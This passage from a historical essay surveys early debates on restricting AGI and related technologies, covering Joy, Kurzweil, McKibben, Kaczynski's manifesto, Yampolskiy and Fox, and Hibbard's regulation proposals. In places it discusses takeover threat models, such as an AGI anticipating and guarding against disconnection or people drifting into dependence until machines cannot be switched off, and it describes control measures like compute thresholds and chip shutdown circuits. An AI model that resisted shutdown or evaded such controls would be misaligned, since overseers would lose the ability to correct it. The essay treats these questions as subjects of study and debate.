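All this reasonably described the machines of 2000, and Joy could have agreed with it. But he was writing about machines 30 years away, and Brown and Duguid gave no reason why a machine could never learn. Most of their case against the robot danger failed once machines did learn. The experts' zero is odd because the question included the word "eventually", and people who build robots have no special knowledge of what nobody will ever build.

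Brown and Duguid had a better answer on self-replication. They cited the economist Thomas Malthus, who calculated around 1800 that in two centuries the population would grow 256-fold and the food supply only ninefold. The population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace. Malthus had extended two trends and ignored everything that might change them. Anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings. A virus that kills too efficiently runs out of hosts, and the artificial replicators of the time worked only in carefully controlled conditions. People can also change those surroundings, as they did with sanitary codes against disease, and they can disconnect a computer from its network. Hughes reports a similar finding about nanotechnology. By one estimate, runaway nanomachines could eat all life on Earth in about a week, but they would probably starve, burn themselves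 up or spread slowly enough for people to respond.

But unlike a germ or a nanomachine, an AGI might foresee that people would disconnect it, and it might take precautions. It would also run on computers and networks that people used for their own purposes, so shutting those down to stop it would mean giving up services they relied on.

### What Joy asked for

Joy did not believe anyone could develop defences in time. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote, by which he meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He knew this went against a basic value of his profession. *Relinquishment*, a Stanford University student project on the essay, quotes his answer that if unlimited access to knowledge puts everyone in danger of extinction, "Truth cannot be the highest goal."

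Joy thought checking compliance would be hard but possible. He wanted a system modeled on the control of biological weapons, but much larger and with inspections of computer networks as well as laboratories. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He accepted that people would lose some privacy and companies some of their trade secrets.

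Joy was much vaguer about where AI research should stop. Sotala and Yampolskiy read him as suggesting that it might be necessary to give up at least some aspects of AGI research, and it is hard to find a more definite position in the essay. He could have drawn the line at robots that build robots, at programs as intelligent as people, or at the faster chips he expected to make both possible. Each choice would have stopped different people's work, and the last would have stopped much of Sun's business. Joy continued his own work on making software more reliable, but he wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe that it made the world more dangerous, and that he could imagine such a day.

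James Hughes, a sociologist who shared Joy's fears, pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention was not a reassuring model for giving up dangerous research. It came into force in 1975 without any means of inspection, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. In 2001 the United States ended negotiations on adding inspections, partly to protect the secrets of its biotechnology companies.

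AI research would be even harder to inspect. Hughes wrote that the idea of a "facility" is irrelevant to it, so monitoring would have to extend throughout the world's computer networks. He suggested building on the groups that already fight computer viruses, which could work with the police to watch for "self-willed information architectures". Sotala and Yampolskiy were slightly more hopeful, because advanced research usually takes a large investment that even modest surveillance might detect. But Joy's own argument assumed that dangerous technology would be cheap, which would make it harder for his inspectors to find.

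### Kurzweil's smaller prohibition

Ray Kurzweil agreed with most of what Joy wrote. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) says he helped bring these dangers to Joy's attention, and that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible. They disagreed about how much research to give up.

Kurzweil thought it impossible to give up a whole field such as nanotechnology, because he saw nanotechnology as the result of a long trend towards smaller parts in every industry, not as a single project. Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, told Congress that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, so most of it would count as nanotechnology by the 2020s. He also argued that a ban would mean telling cancer patients that work on their treatments had ended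 because somebody might misuse the research. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he called relinquishing technological progress "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations.

He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, in which researchers give up specific dangerous technologies while the rest of the field continues. His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, that engineers should not develop machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was to forbid self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. Each machine would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, whose operator could stop the copying by withholding them.

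These rules are precise enough for an engineer to follow and perhaps for an inspector to check. But they apply to nanotechnology, and Kurzweil's essay, his best-known answer to Joy, has no equivalent for AI, the technology he knew most about. Such a rule is hard to devise. For example, a ban on software that copies itself would forbid many harmless programs, and it would not stop the owner of an AGI from making the copies. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Kurzweil came to think that partial relinquishment, regulation and defensive research might not be enough for AGI. He thought the best chance was for society to foster good values, which its machines would then be more likely to reflect. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that some AGIs might never adopt such values, whatever society they developed in.

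One of Kurzweil's arguments came closer to AI. Computer viruses also copy themselves, and people first feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through. Kurzweil estimated that by 2000 the harm they did was less than 0.1% of the benefit from computers and networks. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses do not kill anyone, and answered that people would defend themselves far more vigorously against something that did. That may be true of nanomachines. But people have beaten computer viruses by letting them spread, studying them and writing a cure, which works only if the defenders are cleverer than the attacker and can survive the first attack.

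### Where banned research would go

Kurzweil also warned that a broad ban would drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Hughes thought outlawing a technology would just move it to other countries. The philosopher Max More, the harshest of these critics, asked in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* how Joy meant to stop every company, government and hidden group in the world, when governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" that would become a "frightening dystopia" if anyone tried to enforce it.

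A ban could drive research underground or abroad, and these are different problems. People who work in hiding have less money and fewer colleagues, and cannot easily buy large machines. These limits might not matter to someone making a plague in a small laboratory, but they would greatly hinder anyone building an AGI if that took a large team. A ban might still be worth having even if it only slowed such people down. Researchers who move to a country without a ban avoid these limits, and the only remedy is for that country to adopt the ban too.

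Hughes drew roughly that conclusion, but he favored regulation over a ban. He wanted international agencies that could inspect laboratories and back their decisions with anything from economic sanctions to military force. He had called Joy's proposal to abolish the technologies quixotic, and he admitted that his own might sound equally so.

Hughes preferred regulation because of the history of weapons treaties. Governments had never managed to prohibit a technology that was also useful in peacetime. Countries that renounced biological weapons went on making vaccines, and nobody wanted them to stop. A complete ban on work with dangerous germs would also leave people helpless against natural epidemics and against governments that cheated. Hughes thought that, over several decades, giving up technology might endanger human survival more than continuing with it. This is a serious objection to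 giving up biotechnology, but a weaker one to banning only AGI, since doctors could still develop vaccines without AGI, although perhaps more slowly.

Another of his objections, which Sotala and Yampolskiy report, applies fully to AGI. The drafters of a treaty can at least try to separate a weapon from a vaccine, but there is no clear line between safe and dangerous AGI research. The same improvement in learning or planning may contribute to both a translation program and a machine that nobody can control. Joy's critics seldom noticed that this is a difficulty for regulators too. An agency of the kind Hughes wanted would have to decide which projects needed its permission.

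### Brakes that Joy did not see

Joy wrote that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid thought he saw no brakes because he was looking only at the technology. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer had predicted that uranium would heat homes and power family rockets. As late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but in 2001 there were about 100. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and high costs had held the industry back.

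Genetically modified food was a newer case. In the late 1990s the industry seemed unstoppable. By 2001 Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds, and farmers were uprooting crops for fear that nobody would buy them. Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and was spending hundreds of millions of dollars to deal with the contamination StarLink caused.

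These examples show that a powerful industry can lose when people become alarmed and demand restrictions. Brown and Duguid partly agreed, writing that Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped to prevent the futures they predicted by warning of them, and that Joy was now doing the same. But they took his solution to be individual scientists refusing to do dangerous work, which they thought was weak compared with the threat. They thought courts, governments and consumers could do more. They also feared an exaggerated response, because people had used Malthus's mistaken forecast to justify harsh treatment of the poor in the nineteenth century.

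But the public slowed nuclear power and genetically modified crops after the products existed, and in the case of nuclear power, after serious accidents. People could also refuse to buy the crops. If Joy was right about robots, people might have no chance to respond after the first bad accident, and refusing to buy robots would not protect anyone. Protest and regulation also held back nuclear power much more than nuclear weapons, which several governments built despite decades of public fear. If armies wanted AGI as much as Gubrud expected, nuclear weapons would be the better comparison.

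### McKibben and the idea of enough

In 2003 Bill McKibben, who had written one of the first popular books on climate change, argued for stopping dangerous research even if it never led to an accident. *Enough* deals mostly with the genetic engineering of children, but also with robotics and nanotechnology, each of which he thought could carry people past a point of no return. He argued that life with existing technology was already good enough, at least for people in rich countries, and that more power over human nature would take away what made life worth living. The book opens with a marathon he ran. The race meant something to him because his body made it hard, and a runner engineered for endurance would have nothing to prove.

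Cloer, who interviewed McKibben for *When More Is Less*, reports his view that people need "a reasonable definition of the enough point". In *Enough already*, a hostile review, Ronald Bailey says that McKibben wants to stop biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics "in their tracks". Bailey also quotes McKibben's answer to people who defend these technologies in the name of choice. McKibben called the technologies the most "anti-choice" anyone had ever thought of, because they would eventually take freedom away from every later generation.

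This objection, like Weizenbaum's to computer therapists, would still apply if the machines were proven safe. An obedient AGI that did everything better than people would still leave them with little to strive for. McKibben's point about choice may apply even more strongly to AGI than to genetic engineering, because nobody could opt out of living in a world that AGI had transformed. Parents can at least decline to engineer their own children, though those children may then have to compete with engineered ones.

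It is hard to say when people have enough. A comfortable person in 1800 might have thought life was already good enough, but stopping there would have denied antibiotics to everyone born later. Kurzweil, writing three years before *Enough*, had noted that until fairly recently a single misfortune could ruin most people, and that it could still ruin many. McKibben could answer that ordinary medical progress does not require AGI or redesigned children. But someone with an incurable disease might reasonably want every possible tool, and a general feeling that life is already good does not settle what that person is owed.

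### Five things people gave up

McKibben also tried to show that societies can refuse a technology. He cited China giving up ocean voyages in the 1400s, Japan giving up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries more recently turning against the insecticide DDT, the refrigerant gases called CFCs, and genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy briefly object to each example.

They answer the Chinese example by pointing out that China now has a navy. This shows only that the decision was not permanent, and a pause of several centuries would have been a triumph by Joy's standards. A worse problem is that the Ming court could cancel only its own fleets. It did so largely because of cost and politics, while European countries kept building ships, and British warships defeated China in the 1840s.

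They answer the Japanese example by pointing out that Japan fought in the Second World War. Historians also dispute how far Japan ever gave up its guns. Its rulers let gun production dwindle for more than two centuries, but during that time they faced no serious war at home and kept most foreigners out. Japan rearmed soon after American warships ended its isolation in 1853. A government that fears a rival with AGI lacks the security Japan had before then.

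DDT and CFCs are more encouraging precedents, because several countries acted together to restrict them and no conqueror reversed the restrictions. Governments around the world phased out CFCs under a 1987 agreement. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that both chemicals had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably does not. A supporter of McKibben could offer narrow AI as a substitute, since a program that can only read X-rays can still save lives. But narrow AI would have to satisfy people who wanted AGI because it could do everything, and who expected enormous wealth from it. AGI also did not exist, so nobody could measure its harm as scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer.

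The last example is the least useful precedent for restricting AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that American farmers grow modified crops on a large scale. Europeans who objected could still keep the crops out of their own fields, so their refusal partly succeeded. A country that refused to build AGI would gain much less if its neighbour built one that nobody could control.

All five were also fairly specific things. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who did not think relinquishment was workable, found no case of people permanently giving up a technology with as many uses as AGI. McKibben's examples do refute the claim that people never turn down a technology.

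### What came of the two appeals

Joy's argument got a great deal of attention. By July 2000 he had repeated it at several Aspen Institute forums and on CNN, and Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, was answering it. In October a local New Jersey newspaper ran a long article about it, Dixon's *Manifest Technology* (2000). Some readers objected to Joy's quoting the Unabomber's manifesto.

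The essay came up in Congress three years later, during consideration of a bill to fund nanotechnology. The briefing for an April 2003 hearing, printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, credits Joy with energising the debate but adds that many experts thought his forecasts belonged in science fiction. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said he worried that the debate might turn into "gray goo", not that tiny robots would turn the world into it. Two members wanted to set aside 5% of the research money to study nanotechnology's effects on society, according to *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003). The Human Genome Project had used the same share of its money to study its own effects on society.

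In November 2003 the U.S. Congress passed a nanotechnology law that requires officials to make sure researchers consider ethical and social concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". But the law also funded more of the research that Joy had asked people to give up. There is no evidence that he inspired the clause, although the House committee's briefing included his essay.

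Joy did not found an organisation to campaign for relinquishment. Hughes thought Joy had little effect on policy, though he had introduced many watchdog groups to the dangers and strengthened a growing movement against biotechnology and nanotechnology. One such group, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until its safety had been investigated. ETC's demand was broader than Kurzweil's guidelines and set a clear condition for ending the moratorium, but it concerned nanotechnology, not AI.

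Joy left Sun in 2003 and joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 2005. That October, he and Kurzweil published an article in the *New York Times* condemning scientists for putting the genome of the 1918 influenza virus online, calling the genome a recipe for a weapon. They called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications. Joy had always wanted limits on knowledge, but this proposal covered only one kind of publication in one field, which is what Kurzweil had meant by fine-grained relinquishment.

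McKibben took his case to an audience unlikely to accept it. In May 2006 he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a day of talks at Stanford University that the Singularity Institute helped to organise. An attendee's account, *Is the singularity near?* (2006), names Kurzweil as the lead speaker. McKibben's main cause remained the climate, and he did not build a campaign against AGI either.

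## The Unabomber's manifesto and the charge of Luddism, 1995–2013

Theodore Kaczynski wrote the long passage about intelligent machines near the start of Joy's essay. He was a mathematician who had resigned from teaching at Berkeley and moved to a cabin in the Montana woods. According to *The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen, 2019), he killed three people and wounded 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. The FBI called him the Unabomber, short for "University and Airline Bomber". He killed the owner of a computer shop and gravely injured David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale and a friend of Joy's.

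In 1995 Kaczynski demanded that newspapers print his 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, and threatened more killings if they refused. The FBI advised them to agree, hoping the text would help identify its author. The Washington Post (1995) printed it on 19 September, and Kaczynski's family recognised his way of arguing, which led to his arrest the following spring. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023.

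### Losing control by degrees

In the manifesto, Kaczynski mainly attacks industrial society, which he blames for robbing people of freedom and dignity. Only a few paragraphs deal with AI. He supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people, and that the machines then do all the work. People might let the machines make their own decisions or keep control of them.

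In the scenario where machines make the decisions, Kaczynski expected people to lose power gradually, without deliberately handing it over or the machines seizing it. People would leave more and more decisions to machines because the machines' decisions gave better results. Meanwhile, society would grow so complicated that no human could make the decisions that kept it running. The machines would then be in effective control, because people would depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

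Each step in this argument seems to leave people better off, so it is hard to say where they should have stopped. The argument does not depend on a hostile machine or a single foolish decision. Butler had played with the same idea in 1863, and Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey includes a very similar process among the ways AGI might gain power.

But people can depend on something without losing control of it. A city that depends on its water company can still dismiss the managers, and people who could not live without machines might still replace one that served them badly. Kaczynski could reply that if nobody understands the decisions, nobody can tell which machine to replace. Much therefore depends on whether people, perhaps with the help of other machines, can judge results without following the reasoning behind them, a question he did not discuss.

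Kaczynski thought that if people kept control of the machines, that control would belong to a tiny elite that no longer needed anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else. A kinder one would keep them fed, occupy them with hobbies and put anyone who was dissatisfied through treatment, so that they lived like domestic animals. Even if attempts to build AI failed, he expected ordinary machines to take over the simpler jobs. More and more people would be out of work, and the rest would need ever more training and have to be ever more docile.

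Kaczynski could think of no plausible future that was any better, so he wanted to get rid of industrial society altogether. He did not ask for limits on AI research. He thought modern technology was a single system, and that anyone who tried to keep some of it would end up keeping most of it. He saw that a country that gave up technology on its own might fall under the power of others, so he wanted a worldwide revolution. He admitted the attempt might put dictators in charge of the industrial system, but thought the risk worth taking.

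One of the best replies to Kaczynski came from another opponent of industrial technology, David Watson, who wrote for the radical paper *Fifth Estate*. In *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society* (1996), written under the pen name Fulano, Watson pointed out that people already depend on their machines, so Kaczynski was recommending the suicide he warned about. Kaczynski had written that the world's population would necessarily shrink without industry. If dependence is the danger, people should stop before they depend on the machines. Nobody in 1995 depended on a machine that could do everything better than people, so a ban on building one would have required people to give up far less than a return to life without industry. Kaczynski's argument about AI supports that ban better than it supports his revolution.

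### Kurzweil and Joy quote the passage

Kurzweil brought the passage to the attention of people working on AI. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he printed it at length under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge", naming Kaczynski only at the end. He then described the original Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s because they were losing their livelihoods to them. Kurzweil answered that automation had so far created more jobs than it eliminated. The number of employed Americans had risen from 12 million in 1870, about a third of the population, to 126 million in 1998, about two thirds.

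Kurzweil did not think education could keep people employable forever, because new jobs demand more and more skill and would eventually demand more than any human has. His solution was for people to merge with their technology. He agreed with Kaczynski that unaided humans would fall behind but, unlike Kaczynski, welcomed what would come next.

Later in the chapter, Kurzweil argues with an imaginary reader, who complains that quoting a murderer discredits the Luddites. Kurzweil concedes that the objection is legitimate. He says he is glad Kaczynski is in prison and that Kaczynski's tactics deserve punishment, but he was surprised how much of the manifesto he agreed with. He disagrees with Kaczynski about whether technology does more harm than good, and admits that his own view is a belief he cannot easily demonstrate. When the reader asks whether he would risk the survival of the human race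 for the "spiritual quest" of expanding the mind, he answers, "Yeah, basically."

Kurzweil also accepted Kaczynski's claim that nobody can get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fine-grained relinquishment Kurzweil proposed a year later, which would give up a few dangerous devices and keep the rest of technology.

Kurzweil gave Joy a partial preprint of his book in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) writes that the passage troubled him more than anything else in the book, which did not name the passage's author until the next page. Joy began giving the book to friends to see how they reacted when they learned who had written the passage, and he arranged his essay to surprise his own readers in the same way.

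He then called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, and wrote that he could easily have been the next target. But he thought that calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not dismiss his argument, and he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He took from it a general point about unintended consequences, such as doctors breeding resistant bacteria by overusing antibiotics.

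Joy also raised his worries with Danny Hillis, who had co-founded a supercomputer company. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He was talking about people merging with robots. The same reply would not be reassuring about the future Kaczynski described, because there people lose control by getting used to each small change.

Joy also used Kaczynski in his essay as an example of the extreme individuals whom the new technologies would empower. He wrote that people were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Joy's remedies, treaties and inspectors, require strong governments, whereas Kaczynski wanted to break the power of large organisations.

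### Extinction or domination

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, quoted the part of the passage about drifting into dependence and rejected it. They argued that the real risk is "extinction, not domination".

Yampolskiy and Fox thought Kaczynski's talk of power and control assumed that machines would want to rule people. Humans and other animals evolved a desire to dominate because it helped them survive, but a machine need not have that desire. A machine of roughly human ability might still find it useful to dominate people. A superintelligent machine would not need people's help, and if its goals left out human values, people would probably die out as it used up the resources they need. Yampolskiy and Fox made an exception for a machine that wanted to enslave people as an end in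 itself.

If the machine's goals did include human values, freedom would be among them, and the machine would protect it. People already depend on modern farming and public health systems but generally do not fear them, because they serve human purposes. Yampolskiy and Fox thought the same would be true of a superintelligence with the right goals.

This is a good answer to someone who expects machines to crave power, but Kaczynski did not. In the lines Yampolskiy and Fox quote, he explicitly denies suggesting that the machines would "willfully seize power". By control he meant that people could no longer risk switching the machines off, which could happen even if the machines had no desires. Yampolskiy and Fox come close to agreeing with him a page later, when they warn people not to entrust their future to machines that do not do exactly what people want, because they will not be able to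 take the power back.

Kaczynski wrote only that humanity would then be at the mercy of machines whose behaviour nobody could guess. Yampolskiy and Fox improve on this by giving a specific reason, competition for resources, to expect the worst from a superintelligence with the wrong goals. The two dangers could also be stages of the same disaster, if people came to depend on the machines before discovering their goals.

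In their rebuttal, they assume that a well-designed machine would serve humanity as a whole, so they do not address Kaczynski's scenario of an elite whose machines work perfectly and serve only their owners. Gubrud had worried about obedient machines for a similar reason.

Yampolskiy (2013) used the same quotation differently the next year in a blog post, *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?*, which proposed review boards for AI research. He introduced the quotation as "a similar argument" to his own and identified its author as the Unabomber, but neither condemned nor rebutted him. He also wrote that machines would eventually "come to dominate", the outcome his paper with Fox had dismissed.

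### Neo-Luddites and the attacks in Mexico

Kurzweil's heading referred to a small but real movement. In 1990 the American psychologist Chellis Glendinning published "Notes Toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto", which tried to make "Luddite" a respectable name. She wrote that neo-Luddites opposed only technologies that damage people, communities and nature. But her list of technologies to dismantle was long, and included nuclear power, genetic engineering, television and computers. One of her objections to computers was that they concentrate political power. In 1995 Kirkpatrick Sale published a history of the Luddites, *Rebels Against the Future*, and smashed a computer with a sledgehammer on a New York stage.

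Glendinning and Sale mainly attacked existing machines, for harm they thought those machines were already doing. Someone who wanted to dismantle every computer had little reason to single out AGI. Such a person could have supported the same ban as someone who feared only AGI, but the two would soon have disagreed about what else to ban, because fear of AGI was no reason to give up television.

Kaczynski's manifesto linked the neo-Luddites to a murderer, and some of them did little to distance themselves from him. Sale wrote in *The Nation* that the manifesto's author was a rational man whose main beliefs were reasonable. Watson admitted in *Fifth Estate* that some people secretly rooted for the bomber, who seemed to be all that "we technophobes had" in place of a mass movement. An essay published by Ars Electronica (1996), an Austrian festival of art and technology, called him "the poster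 boy for neo-Luddite resistance" and described the newsgroups and websites that celebrated him.

Some people also copied his violence. In 2011 a Mexican group whose name means roughly "Individuals Tending to the Wild" claimed responsibility for attacks on researchers. That August, one of its bombs injured two professors at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. The group cited Kaczynski and directed much of its anger at nanotechnology. Its stated fears included gray goo, the runaway self-copying machines that Joy had also written about. But the group, like Kaczynski and unlike Joy, opposed technological civilisation as a whole.

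### Whether it matters who made the argument

Kaczynski's crimes are not evidence about what happens to people who depend on machines, because the passage is an argument whose steps anyone can examine, with no observations that readers have to take on trust. In Joy's experiment, friends who had found the passage reasonable learned nothing more about machines when they turned the page and saw who wrote it. Butler had made a version of the argument in 1863, and if it was a fair point then, Kaczynski's killings did not weaken it.

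An author's character matters when readers have to rely on his judgement. Kaczynski offered little support for his claim that every plausible future with industry ends badly, and his belief that murder would improve matters makes his judgement on that question hard to trust.

Moen traces Kaczynski's path to violence more to his values than to his predictions. Kaczynski counted the harms of technology but gave almost no weight to benefits such as vaccines and sewers, although life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. He wrote that people without modern medicine could accept the risk of disease stoically, but did not explain why modern people could not accept their own troubles the same way. Someone who sees almost nothing good in industrial society will also see little to lose by destroying it. Readers who value vaccines can accept his argument about dependence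 without thinking so little would be lost. Moen notes that Bostrom shares some of Kaczynski's worries but recommends research on existential risk and stronger international cooperation.

The case against quoting Kaczynski is stronger than the case against believing the argument. Weinstein, a political theorist, ignored the manifesto at first because people in his profession are taught to be sceptical of ideas that are current only because force backs them. Moen also worries about making violence an effective way to spread ideas, but he discussed Kaczynski anyway because the views were already famous and careful criticism might put some people off them.

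Kurzweil and Joy could have avoided this problem by stating the argument in their own words or quoting Butler. Instead they quoted Kaczynski, which gave him more of the attention he had killed people to get.

### What the association cost

Critics used the quotation against Joy. On 13 March 2000, the day his essay went on sale, Clark (2000) told a transhumanist mailing list in *Luddites are everywhere!* that Joy had expressed sympathy for Kaczynski's ideas, if not his methods. Clark called the essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and found it a little sad to see this attitude in the heart of Silicon Valley. Woudhuysen, in *Tidings of Joy (NOT)*, complained of "a friendly reference to the Unabomber". According to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), sensationalists "or perhaps Sun's business rivals" had pounced on the quotation.

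The quotation was also useful to Kaczynski's side. Joy's account of showing the passage to friends appears in the opening pages of *Technological Slavery*, a collection of Kaczynski's writings, where publishers usually put praise for a book.

Joy evidently expected to be accused of Luddism. After a long account of his career he wrote, "I trust it is clear that I am not a Luddite." A columnist in CreativePro's *Notes from the Epicenter* thought Joy had included the biography mostly to prove this, and added that nobody had doubted it.

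Joy's more serious critics seldom called him a Luddite. Virginia Postrel, whose *Joy, to the World* in Reason was among the fiercest attacks, remarked that he had "snagged" one scenario from the manifesto but did not use the label. Like Max More, she thought nobody could enforce relinquishment without tyranny, and she added that six billion people would never agree on what to give up. Neither objection depended on Joy's use of Kaczynski. Brown and Duguid, in *The Invisible Future*, wrote that Joy "is clearly no Luddite" and compared him with Einstein and Oppenheimer, who had warned about nuclear technology.

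People took Joy's essay seriously even though it quoted the Unabomber's manifesto. Markoff reported on it respectfully and described Joy as one of the country's leading technical authorities. Wired wrote that members of Congress, Nobel laureates and people close to President Clinton had joined the debate, and printed a letter from an engineer who thought the essay deserved a Nobel Prize.

Twelve years later the Singularity Institute put its name on the paper by Yampolskiy and Fox, which quoted Kaczynski. Yampolskiy's blog post also suggests that he was not very worried about being associated with Kaczynski, since he could easily have added a sentence of disapproval and did not.

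There is little evidence that the association silenced people who would otherwise have called for restriction. Joy noticed that many people who knew about the dangers were "strangely silent". When he pressed them, they told him that the worries were old and that experts were already studying them. He does not mention anyone who was afraid of being called a Luddite. Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected relinquishment because they thought it would not work. But people do not always give their real reasons, and someone who dropped an argument out of embarrassment would be unlikely to write about it.

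The word "Luddite" probably did some harm of its own, because critics could apply it to people who had never quoted Kaczynski and did not want to ban anything. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse. It named Elon Musk, who ran two technology companies and had just helped found OpenAI, an AI laboratory. If critics could call Musk a Luddite, they could also apply the word to people who asked only for safety research.

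## Proposals to regulate AI research or limit computer power, 2001–2012

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted laws to determine what superintelligent machines would care about. He was not hostile to the technology, and he closed his first article on such machines with a message to them, saying he wished he could hear their music and laugh at their jokes.

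In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard expected people to build such machines within about a hundred years. He agreed with Joy that a ban was unlikely, because voters would be too tempted by the prospect of wealth without work, but he thought they would accept a rule that intelligent machines must love all humans. He wrote that people like safety rules for cars and household chemicals because the rules make those products serve them better.

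### A law about what machines want

Hibbard used "love" to mean something an engineer could try to build. A learning machine needs a signal that indicates which of its actions went well. Hibbard proposed training a simple machine to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using it to provide the basic reward for a more powerful machine, which would learn to do whatever made people happy. He preferred this to Asimov's laws because laws are ambiguous, and he did not want to face a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

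He foresaw some of the dangers, including that a machine that maximised average happiness might arrange the deaths of unhappy people. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he suggested that the machine should try hardest to help the least happy, and should keep counting anyone who died as maximally unhappy, so that killing a miserable person would never improve the score. He also wanted the machine to weigh long-term satisfaction with life much more heavily than immediate pleasure.

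Hibbard's deeper worry was political. He thought people had moved towards equal rights partly because they are roughly equal in intelligence. He feared that a machine that could know everyone in the world well and predict their actions would end that equality and give its owners enormous power.

Hibbard distrusted the people most likely to build powerful AI. The Singularity Institute had written that any rules Congress passed would probably be "completely unworkable", and that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to make AI friendly. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) replied that researchers would not make the decisions. The most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers, not on the $5,000 machine on a researcher's desk, and companies would design them to make profits, while governments would design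 them to gain political and military power. A researcher with a breakthrough would publish it, sell it or already be working for one of these organisations, or a government might seize it, as he said governments had done with research on codes in the 1970s.

Hibbard therefore wanted a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules on it. Although government was one of the two groups he distrusted, he thought a large public movement, like the environmental movement, would force elected governments to protect everyone's interests. But he also wrote that lobbyists usually get the policy they want when the public is not paying attention, and in 2005 hardly anyone outside a few mailing lists was paying attention to superintelligence. In May 2006 Hibbard complained that the Singularity Summit had no speaker in favour of regulation. The speakers did include McKibben, who wanted to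 stop the technology altogether.

Yudkowsky (2003) answered the critique within a day. He thought Hibbard was worrying about the wrong people, since few want to destroy the world and the danger was that somebody would do it by accident. He doubted that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe. He himself knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them.

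If nobody can specify what a safe project looks like, that is a serious objection to a law prescribing a safe design. It also seems to support a stricter law, because an inspector would have no grounds for approving any project. Yudkowsky did not draw this conclusion, and Hibbard thought a ban was technically impossible.

### The rule Hibbard drafted

The argument went on for weeks on a mailing list about the singularity. On 26 May Hibbard set out three possible policies: prohibit AI, leave it alone, or regulate it. He put the chance of unsafe AI without regulation at close to 100%. Yudkowsky then asked for one specific rule, described in enough detail to enforce, and said that every advocate of regulation so far had failed to provide one.

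Hibbard answered on 29 May. His rule would cover any machine that learns and can perform more than a set number of operations a second. He guessed that this limit should be about 10^15. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only reward. Ordinary uses that needed more power but posed no danger of becoming intelligent could get exemptions case by case.

In the strict version, only a government project could build machines above the limit. Hibbard compared this project to the Manhattan Project and wanted it to include several competing designs. In the milder version, private groups could get a licence, but inspectors would work inside their teams and the designers would have to prove they had followed the rule.

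To catch anyone else, he proposed monitoring the hardware, since chips were made in far fewer places than they were used. Manufacturers could add a circuit to every chip faster than about 10^11 or 10^12 operations a second. The circuit would detect when the chip was part of a large cluster working on a single problem, and shut it down unless the owner had an inspection certificate. Alternatively, only inspected computing centres could be allowed to buy such chips. Police would recruit informers among AI designers, and an international body like the one that inspects nuclear plants would coordinate the work between countries.

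Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that Hibbard called for international regulation but did not "go into much detail". That is a fair description of the 2005 essay they cited, which doesn't propose a threshold or inspectors. Hibbard's 2003 message is more specific than anything Joy had written about AI. In it, he acknowledged that his proposal might fail if someone reached human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations a second, or if Saddam Hussein bought a million PlayStations.

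He defined learning as any change over time in how a system responds to its inputs, which would cover a spam filter on a large enough computer. He thought regulation would be counter-productive until a project made a breakthrough, but did not say who would recognise the breakthrough or how quickly a legislature would have to act. He expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and an explosive rise in intelligence, and conceded that regulation would come too late if he was wrong.

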